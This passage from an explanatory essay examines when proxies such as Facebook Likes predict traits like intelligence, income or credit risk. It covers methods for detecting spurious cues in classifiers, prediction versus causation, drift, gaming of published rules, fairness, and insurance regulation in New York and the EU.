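Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that in linear problems IRM fails to find the best invariant predictor more often than it succeeds. In nonlinear problems it can fail badly unless the new data are similar to the training data, even though it was designed to handle dissimilar data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of IRM can miss the right invariance even on very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which data are sampled.

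Better algorithms can solve only part of this problem. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed problems in which an exhaustive search can find the invariant relation from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume. They also showed that under certain shifts, the data required grows with the inverse square of the difference between settings, so halving the difference between two countries would quadruple the data needed.

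### Stability and direction

A stable relation doesn't show which variable is the cause. If ten countries had the same spread of schooling and the same Facebook feed, liking science pages would predict scores equally well in all ten, although it doesn't affect anyone's reasoning. Finding the curly-fries link in several countries likewise wouldn't show that liking the page makes people cleverer.

Comparing different populations can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. Suppose that in every country, 6% of high scorers and 3% of other people like the "Science" page, because clever people enjoy science more. High scorers then make up a third of the page's fans in a country where 20% of people are high scorers, and two-thirds where half are. The share of fans who score high doubles between the two countries, while the share of high scorers who like the page stays at 6%.

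If an indicator is an effect of a trait, their relationship can therefore be stable when we predict the indicator from the trait, even if it isn't when we predict the trait from the indicator. Huh and Baidya (2022) built a training method on a similar idea in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. The method keeps the average feature value for each label constant across settings, instead of the average label for each feature value. They proved that with enough settings, this gives invariant predictors in general linear problems. For Facebook pages, the pattern would only be a hint, since countries also differ in who gets to see a page.

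### Editing what the model sees

Testing whether a model depends on an indicator is easier, because researchers can edit the model's input as often as they like and compare the predictions.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface cues, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the cues that are significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier overpredicts that label on texts that contain the cue but whose correct label is different. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites some texts to remove the cue without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the predicted probability of the label falls by a clear margin, the classifier depends on the cue.

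| Task | Classifier | Cues tested by editing | Cues it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| the same | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| whether an online comment is toxic | BERT and RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| whether a film review is positive (SST-2) | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| the same (IMDB) | BERT | 8 | 0 |

The classifiers did not always use cues that were strongly associated with a label. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of the associated label were 10 times as high, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on this pattern. RoBERTa also did not use three cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data.

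The classifier may have used words such as "wonderful" despite the zeros for film reviews. An edit that keeps a review positive presumably leaves other positive words in place or adds new ones, so the prediction is unlikely to change. The method shows whether a particular cue is necessary for a classifier's prediction when the rest of the meaning stays the same.

Edits can also change more than researchers intend. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. When several cues occurred in one text, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each cue. When the researchers removed cues from the toxic-comment data one at a time, one of the ten cues no longer passed the test on BERT.

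Similar tests exist for images. *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds signs of one disease to a healthy chest X-ray. Existing models also gave higher probabilities for diseases that the tool had not added, which suggests that they rely on diseases occurring together. *Mask of Truth* reports a simpler test that covers parts of the image. This gave strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant regions of chest X-rays, but for glaucoma, an eye disease, the networks' accuracy gave no sign of a shortcut. Masking also won't reveal when a network uses the wrong feature within the right region.

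### Accuracy where the cue misleads

Group-wise accuracy, introduced earlier with the water birds, tests a model's dependence on a cue without editing the inputs. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately created misleading cues in breast scans from more than 900 patients. In one experiment, every training image with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner, and every image without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. Other experiments used the image's orientation or the patient's ethnicity as the cue. The validation images, which the researchers used to choose the best model, had the same cue as the training images, but the test images did not.

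| Cue in the training data | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (smallest data set) | 71–75% | 77–79% |
| ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| scanner strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| image orientation | 100% | 52% |

People can't see the difference between images from the two scanners, but the networks relied on it almost completely. All three cues predicted the label perfectly in training, yet ethnicity did much less damage, probably because it is harder to recognise from a scan. The strength of a cue's correlation with the label is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how much a model depends on that cue.

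Once researchers have identified a misleading cue, they can try to correct the model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for doing this under difficult conditions. Four of their five image collections had two versions of 800 training images each. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of cases, and each of the two groups in which it misled had eight training images. In one task, the network had to tell whether a small square was bright or dark, and the cue was the brightness of the background. Before correction, this network was 97.5% accurate on validation data but 1.8% accurate on the worst group of the test data.

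The table averages their results over all nine data sets.

| Method | What it does | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | retrains the last layer on groups of equal size | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | gives more weight to groups with high error | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | removes the cue from the network's internal representation | 75.2% | 47.9% |
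| RR-ClArC | penalises sensitivity to the cue | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | adds edited images with corrected labels | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD edits an image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the correct answer has not changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. The method had the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine data sets. But the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD used information that the other methods lacked. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage because it works best with fresh data and usually got only eight images per group, most of which the network had already memorised. On one version of a cancer data set, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

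The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender used an automated tool to produce these labels, they were usable for only five of the nine data sets, and in one small group of photos only 20% were right. On the cancer images, the tool picked out a black bar that appeared in a few pictures of healthy tissue. Some groups had so few images that an accidental cue was easier to find than the intended one.

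Ravuru and Srivastava had more data and used code to sort texts into groups automatically. For toxic comments, they measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments that mentioned each of eight identities, such as a religion. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On the sentence task, a different method corrected BERT best, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test where shared words are misleading and guessing gives 50%. Much of BERT's dependence on shared words evidently remained.

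### Probes that find the wrong thing

Some researchers look for cues inside the network instead. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept, such as "horse", from a network's internal activity. If the probe is accurate, they usually conclude that it has found the network's representation of horses.

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) showed that this conclusion is unsafe. The researchers trained a probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without, then collected 50 other images without a horse that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one. They trained a second probe to classify those mistakes as horses, so it never saw a real horse. Across 148 concepts, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images and those trained on mistakes averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

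The two kinds of probe also had similar directions in the network's activity. Their average similarity was 0.62, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity follows from the design, because the first probe determined the second one's examples. Some of the mistakes may also have involved animals that really do look like horses, so the background may not account for all of the shared signal.

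A probe for horses can be accurate largely because it detects what usually surrounds a horse. This matters for methods such as P-ClArC, which remove a direction from the network on the assumption that it represents the cue and little else. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For a probe, that would mean testing it on horses in unusual places and on fields without horses.

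### What each explanation predicts for Curly Fries

The table shows the results we would expect under each explanation of the curly-fries link if it were the only one. Every row assumes new test-takers, so a link that arose by chance would disappear in all of them. A causal link has two columns because the expected results depend on its direction. The last row is the same for every explanation because it concerns only the model.

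| Test | Chance | Shared cause | Copying | Exposure | Like → score | Score → Like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do fans in a new sample score higher? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Did fans score higher before they liked the page? | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| If researchers show the page to random people, without friends' names, do high scorers like it more? | no | only if the cause affects taste | no | no | no | yes |
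| Does the link appear in countries where a similar page spread separately? | no | if the same cause operates there | perhaps, in either direction | if feeds there favour the same people | yes | yes |
| Do scores rise when researchers assign people to follow the page? | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Do people's scores rise after they like the page, by more than other people's? | no | only if the cause changes too | no | no | yes | no |
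| Does a model's prediction change when researchers edit the Like? | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly |

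## When a proxy is good enough to use

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the decision it is for. A company that wants to advertise puzzle books to clever people can target fans of the Curly Fries Facebook page without knowing why they score higher on reasoning tests, as long as they do. A school that wants to raise its pupils' scores needs to know the reason, because getting pupils to like the page will help only if the page improves reasoning.

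### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. A policymaker who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome, the effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

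dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first part is the direct benefit of the action. An umbrella is worth more the more it rains, so estimating this part requires predicting Y. The second part is the benefit of changing the outcome, and it depends on ∂Y/∂X₀, a causal effect. The second part is zero for an umbrella, because umbrellas don't affect the weather, and the first part is zero for a rain dance, because the dance is useless unless it brings rain.

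Kleinberg and colleagues applied this to hip and knee replacements among older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They fitted a model to the insurance records of 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. Of the 1% the model rated most at risk, 44% died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with about 4% of all patients. (The paper's text gives 56%, but only the 44% in its table fits the statement that this group accounted for a tenth of the futile operations.) The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, and including them would have made the decision partly a causal one.

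Giving the operations of the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk of death to healthier patients would avoid an estimated 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also postpone surgery for an estimated 38,533 people who would have lived long enough to benefit.

Most decisions need both a prediction and a causal effect, though not for the same purpose.

| Decision | What a prediction can answer | What requires a causal effect |
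|---|---|---|
| Advertising a puzzle book | who is likely to be clever | whether the advertisement makes people buy the book |
| Lending | who is likely to repay | whether a higher interest rate makes people default |
| Hiring | who is likely to do the job well | whether training would improve their work |
| Raising test scores | which pupils are likely to need help | whether a lesson, or a Facebook page, improves their scores |

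A prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose 5% of a page's fans default on their loans, compared with 4% of other people. A lender charges fans more interest, and the larger payments push their default rate up to 6%. The next year's data will make the page look like a better indicator, although the lender caused the extra defaults. *From algorithms to action*, on cancer care, explains that models of this kind assume doctors will keep treating patients as they have in the past, so their accuracy doesn't show whether using them would help patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* recommends monitoring changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes rather than mainly accuracy.

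### How large the errors are

If a decision needs only a prediction, the size of the errors matters next. The 2013 model's correlation of 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in intelligence scores, leaves a typical error on the IQ scale of

15 × √(1 − 0.39²) = 13.8 points

Guessing 100 for everyone gives a typical error of 15, so the model is only 8% better. Suppose it predicts 110 for someone. If the errors follow a bell curve, the person's real score could easily be anywhere from 83 to 137, and there is nearly a one in four chance that it is below 100.

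The same model is much more useful for choosing a group. Of the 10% of people with the highest predictions, about 26% would be among the top 10% of scorers, compared with 10% of people chosen at random. That improvement would be useful to an advertiser, but if a university used the model to find the top tenth, about three-quarters of the students it admitted would not be in it.

Even one weak indicator can be worth using if mistakes do little harm. In the earlier invented example, 30% of a page's fans were high scorers, compared with 20% of the population, and the correlation was only 0.08. Suppose that showing someone an advertisement costs 2 cents and that only high scorers respond, bringing in 8 cents each on average. Showing it to everyone loses 0.4 cents per person (0.2 × 8 − 2), while showing it only to fans earns 0.4 cents per person (0.3 × 8 − 2). The advertiser breaks even when 25%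 of viewers are high scorers (2/8), which is above the population's share but below the fans' share. Seven in ten fans see an advertisement that doesn't interest them, which does them little harm.

In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) report that their best model using only Facebook data predicted income with a correlation of 0.43. They judged this accurate enough for targeted marketing but not for negotiating a salary, because its predictions were too imprecise to distinguish someone who earns $70,000 from someone who earns $75,000.

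Better data may not help much when the decision concerns a person's future, as in lending or hiring. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, note that predictions of life outcomes can be surprisingly inaccurate despite advances in AI. To find out why, they interviewed 40 families that a study had followed for decades.

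### What the indicator adds

An indicator can predict well and still be useless to someone who already has other information. Matz and colleagues tested this with 2,623 American Facebook users, who reported their income in 2015 and gave access to their Likes and status updates. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual income in held-out tests.

| Already in the model | Without Facebook data | With Likes | With status updates |
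|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| age, gender and ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| education | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| all socio-demographic data | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Likes doubled the accuracy of a model that used only age, gender and ethnicity, but they added nothing once the model also used education, industry and the typical income in the person's ZIP code. Status updates still raised the share of variation explained from about 18% to 23%.

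A short formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that two predictions correlate with income at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at r₁₂. When a linear regression combines them, the second adds nothing if

r₂ = r₁ × r₁₂

In this case 0.27 = 0.42 × 0.64, so Likes would add nothing if their prediction correlated at 0.64 with the socio-demographic one. If the two predictions had been uncorrelated, combining them would have given a correlation of √(0.42² + 0.27²) = 0.50. Matz and colleagues didn't report how strongly the two were correlated. Likes might also have added a little information and about as much noise, since the model summarised them in 300 numbers per person.

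Fitting the model with and without a single page, then comparing the results on new people, shows whether that page improves the predictions. A company that already knows its customers' ages and education would probably gain nothing from the Curly Fries page, even if its link to intelligence is real. The comparison should also include simpler ways of getting the same information. Matz and colleagues point out that an employer who wants to know what an applicant earns can ask what salary the applicant expects.

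### Whether the link lasts

Both checks assume that the future will resemble the data. *Drift* is change over time in the relation between an indicator and a trait, and an ordinary held-out test can't detect it. A random split puts people from every year in both the training data and the test data, so the model is always tested on years it was trained on.

A company can check how well a proxy stays accurate over time by fitting the model to data from before a certain date and, without refitting it, measuring its accuracy on people who came later. Suppose the accuracy is 0.39 in a random split, 0.35 on people from the following six months and 0.25 on people from two years later. A company that refits the model every six months can expect about 0.35 or a little more, and one that never refits it should expect the accuracy to keep falling. The test requires new measurements of the trait itself.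 Because official flu figures kept arriving, outsiders could see that Google Flu Trends was failing, but a company that predicts intelligence from Likes rarely tests its customers' intelligence directly.

*Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) provides the longest record of how Facebook Likes relate to personality traits. In 2018, 601 Italian Facebook users took a ten-question personality test and shared all their page Likes from the previous ten years. The researchers sorted the Likes into 20 topics, such as nightclubs or musicians, and calculated how each topic correlated with each trait in each year.

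The correlations between personality traits and Likes were small. The strongest average over the ten years was −0.15, between conscientiousness and liking pages about musicians and entertainment. Marengo and Settanni found the correlations mostly stable, except those for openness to experience, which were stronger for recent Likes than for old ones in seven of the topics. People high in openness look for new interests, so their old Likes may be out of date.

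However, the test for changes was not very sensitive. It compared all 45 pairs of years and corrected for the number of comparisons. With 601 people, a correlation had to change by roughly 0.19 to count as significant, more than the strongest average correlation in the study. One of these associations could have dropped to zero without the test detecting it.

The study also looked back at existing data rather than fitting a model to Likes from 2009 and using it in 2018. Its topics came from Facebook's broad page categories. Liking musicians in general may remain informative for a decade even if the meaning of liking a particular band changes completely. The results are therefore mildly encouraging for models that use thousands of Likes, but provide little evidence about a single page such as Curly Fries.

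### When people know the rule

Drift can also come from people who learn how the model works. Liking a page takes almost no effort, so people may do it just to get a reward that depends on it. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as *strategic classification*, in which people change their indicators to suit a published rule for sorting them.

Of the same 1,000 people as before, 200 are high scorers and 100 like the page. A foundation starts giving grants to fans of the page because 30% of them are high scorers. High scorers and others are equally likely to hear about the rule, and everyone who hears about it clicks Like.

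| Who hears about the rule | Fans | High scorers among fans |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| a tenth of the people who don't like the page | 190 | 47 (25%) |
| everyone | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

Once everyone knows that a Like is being used as a proxy, it is no longer informative. Even if only one in ten non-fans finds out, the page loses about half its value as an indicator.

An indicator that takes effort to produce can stay more reliable if it takes less effort for the people it is meant to identify. Suppose the foundation instead rewards people who finish a set of hard puzzles, which takes high scorers 10 hours and everyone else 50 hours. If the grant is worth 30 hours of work to everyone, only high scorers will finish the puzzles, and the indicator identifies them perfectly. If the grant is worth 60 hours, everyone will finish them, and the indicator no longer separates the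 two groups. Publishing a rule can therefore make an indicator more informative, but only while the reward is worth more than the work required of high scorers and less than the work required of everyone else.

It also matters whether the indicator causes the outcome. If a lender rewards applicants for having savings, some will save more, and their savings will help them repay. But applicants who like a social media page to please the lender are no more likely to repay than before.

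Companies can slow imitation by keeping their models secret, but secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to find out whether a model is fair.

### Who bears the errors

A model can be equally accurate about the people it approves in two groups and still make far more mistakes about one group. Suppose a lender approves only people who like a certain page, because 95% of the page's fans in each group repay. Each group has 1,000 people, 900 of whom would repay, but the page is more popular in the first group, so the lender rejects more people in the second group who would have repaid.

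| Group | Approved (fans) | Approved people who repay | Refused people who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 380 (95%) | 520 of 900 (58%) |
| Second | 100 | 95 (95%) | 805 of 900 (89%) |

The lender sees a repayment rate of 95% in both groups, but a reliable person in the second group is much more likely to be refused, only because fewer people in that group like the page. The lender can't discover the mistake from its own records, because nobody learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

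An indicator can also be a proxy for a *protected trait*, such as race or religion, which the law forbids companies to use. Leaving race out of the model doesn't prevent this, as the example of political taste and Black musicians showed. A company can check whether an indicator is only a proxy for race by comparing people within each racial group, as in the example with graduates. If the indicator still predicts the outcome within those groups, it contains information besides race, but using it may still put one group at a disadvantage.

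### Typing errors and unpaid furniture

Companies already use indicators much like Curly Fries to decide whom to trust with money. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied a German online furniture shop that sends goods first and asks for payment within 14 days. Their data covered about 270,000 purchases between October 2015 and December 2016. For most customers, the shop had a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's past borrowing and payments. It also recorded ten details that the researchers call the *digital footprint*, such as the customer's device and email provider. The table shows how often customers with a bureau score failed to pay even after three reminders.

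| Customers | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|
| all | 0.94% |
| with an email address from T-Online, a provider with affluent customers | 0.51% |
| with a Yahoo address | 1.96% |
| using an Apple mobile system | 1.07% |
| using Android | 1.79% |
| using Android and a Yahoo address | 4.30% |
| who mistyped their email address | 5.09% |

Berg and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, the measure from the knee X-ray study, on which guessing gives 50%. The bureau score alone reached 68.3%, the footprint alone 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%. The footprint therefore passes the added-value test that Likes failed for income. It was almost unrelated to the bureau score, with a correlation of about 0.1. The 2020 version of *On the Rise of FinTechs* describes the footprint as matching the bureau score, which is fair given the 1.3-point difference.

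The model's accuracy fell by less than a point when it was fitted to a random half of the data and tested on the other half. Both halves came from the same 15 months, so this did not test for drift. But there is some evidence that the footprint captures something lasting. Among customers who returned, typically more than a year later, bureau scores had tended to move in the direction the footprint predicted.

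The researchers suggest reasons for some of the links. Owners of Apple devices tend to have higher incomes, and people who shop at night may have less self-control. They didn't test these explanations or try to settle on one. Fraud may explain another link, since between 10% and 15% of the defaults were fraud and fraudsters often create email addresses with numbers in them.

Even the strongest single indicator is wrong about most of the people it flags. About 95% of the customers who mistyped their address paid for their furniture, so a shop that refused them all would turn away 19 paying customers for every defaulter. But the footprint worked about as well for customers with no credit history, whom a lender that relied only on bureau scores might refuse outright.

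Berg and colleagues also discuss whether people could imitate the traits of reliable borrowers. Buying a new phone or paying for an email account is expensive, and people find it hard to change habits such as shopping on impulse or making typing mistakes. But anyone can open an email account with their own name in the address, a detail associated with fewer defaults. The researchers worry even more that people who adapt might become afraid to express themselves online. They mention one lender whose model rejects applicants who write a lot about their souls on Facebook.

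### Why credit scores predict insurance claims

Car insurers in the United States have used credit scores to set drivers' premiums since the early 1990s. Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, analysed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from the political debate that followed. State regulators at first doubted that the scores predicted insurance claims. Within a few years, statistical studies had convinced most of them, but the regulators still wanted to know why the scores predicted claims.

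Insurers suggested that careless people both miss loan payments and drive badly:

low credit score ← carelessness → more claims

Some regulators had another explanation. A driver with little money can't afford to repair a dented car, so they claim on the insurance, while a richer driver pays for the repair and keeps a clean record:

low credit score ← low income → more claims

Both diagrams are forks, so raising a driver's credit score would not make their driving safer in either one. The diagrams fit the data equally well because the scores predict claims, not accidents. When a congressman asked in 2010 whether the scores also predicted accidents, a witness replied that they had not seen a study showing this. But many of the officials thought it fair to charge people more for being careless but not for being poor.

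The officials also objected to particular indicators. Information missing from a credit file could lower a score, even if the lender had failed to report it. Never having borrowed could also lower a score, though many of the officials considered it a virtue. Twenty-nine states adopted all or part of a model law that requires insurers to make exceptions for people whose credit suffered because of events such as serious illness, divorce or job loss. By 2016 every state limited the use of credit scores in car or home insurance, but only four banned it.

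### Is accuracy enough?

Insurers argued that if credit scores predict costs, it is fair to base prices on them. Otherwise, they said, people with good scores would have to pay more to cover the claims of people with bad ones. This argument persuaded voters. According to Kiviat, a 2006 ballot proposal in Oregon to ban the practice had been ahead in the polls, and insurers spent $5 million opposing it.

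An actuary at a Florida hearing said that nobody can prove a causal link for any factor that insurers use. Even past accidents don't cause future ones, so a rule requiring such proof would leave insurers with nothing to base prices on.

Requiring a reason can also reduce accuracy. In *A prediction-focused approach to personality modeling*, Lavi, Rosenblatt and Gilead (2022) used answers to 100 questions from nearly 400,000 myPersonality users to construct five new personality dimensions, chosen only for how well they predicted outcomes such as intelligence and depression. Across 28 outcomes, the new dimensions explained on average 38% more of the variation than the five standard traits did. They were significantly better for 14 outcomes and significantly worse for 3. But they are harder to interpret. For example, respecting others and not believing oneself to be better than others usually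 go together, but they have opposite effects on the score for one of the new dimensions.

People who want an explanation for a proxy's predictions have practical arguments as well as moral ones. An applicant who knows why they were refused can point out a mistake or try to fix the problem. Knowing why credit scores predict claims also helps an insurer guess when the correlation will stop holding. If claims depend on who can afford repairs, for example, a recession could change the correlation.

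The moral argument has wide public support. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, reports a nationally representative survey about the data that car insurers and lenders use, from credit scores to web browsing history. Americans considered some kinds of data much fairer than others, even when told that the data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults.

The actuary was right that proof of causation is too much to ask, but most of the officials wanted only a plausible explanation, which may be too little. People can invent one for almost any correlation, as the stories about curly fries showed, and insurers and regulators each had one that suited them. An explanation is much more useful if someone tests it. If carelessness links credit scores to claims, the scores should also predict accidents that drivers never report to their insurers. If income is the link, the scores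 should predict claims much less well among drivers with the same income. Insurers could test both explanations with data on income and accidents, and regulators could then make a better-informed decision than they could from either explanation alone.

People should also get more explanation when the stakes are higher. Hardly anyone needs to know why they were shown an advertisement for puzzle books. Someone whose insurance premium doubles has a much stronger claim to an explanation, especially if the law requires them to buy insurance.

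### What the law requires

New York's insurance regulator favors giving reasons. In July 2024, the Department of Financial Services adopted a circular on insurers' use of AI and external consumer data, which could include Facebook Likes, to decide whom to insure and at what price. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explains that circulars don't change the law but show how the department interprets it and what it is likely to enforce.

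Under the circular, accuracy is not enough. External data must have a statistically significant, rational and not unfairly discriminatory relationship to the risk, according to *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024). Insurers should also be able to explain the logical relationship between the data and a customer's risk. During the consultation, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) suggested that the department refer to a definition of "rational explanation" that insurance regulators had already written.

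Insurers should check for discrimination in three steps:

1. They test whether the data or model puts a protected group, or otherwise similar customers, at a disproportionate disadvantage. If not, they can stop.
2. If it does, they look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is none, they have to change the model and start again.
3. If there is one, they search for a less discriminatory alternative that still meets their business needs. If they find one, they have to change the model, and if not, they repeat the search at least once a year.

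Insurers should run these tests before using a model, at least once a year afterwards, and whenever they make a major change to it. The records they keep may include yearly tests for drift. Insurers don't have to collect data on customers' race for this purpose, but can infer it with accepted statistical methods.

The circular tells insurers to evaluate how far external data correlate with a protected trait in a way that may result in unfair discrimination. Some readers may take this to cover any indicator that correlates with race, but Debevoise reads it as covering only indicators that predict mainly because of that correlation. A comparison within racial groups would show which indicators these are. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) notes that the draft would have required insurers to show that their data were not a proxy for unlawful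 discrimination. Under the final version, insurers who find a correlation should consider whether they have a legitimate business need for the data.

Customers are entitled to the specific reasons for a refusal or a higher price, including the source of the information. An insurer can't withhold these reasons by saying the model is a supplier's trade secret. An insurer that charged New Yorkers less for liking the Curly Fries page would therefore have to say so, and would struggle to explain how the page relates to the risk.

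The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of prediction since February 2025. One ban covers *social scoring*, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to people being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. A public agency that cut people's housing benefits because of the pages they liked online would very likely break this rule.

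The other ban covers predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Neither ban exempts models that predict well. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, along with pricing life and health insurance, and requires documentation and human oversight for such systems, among other requirements.
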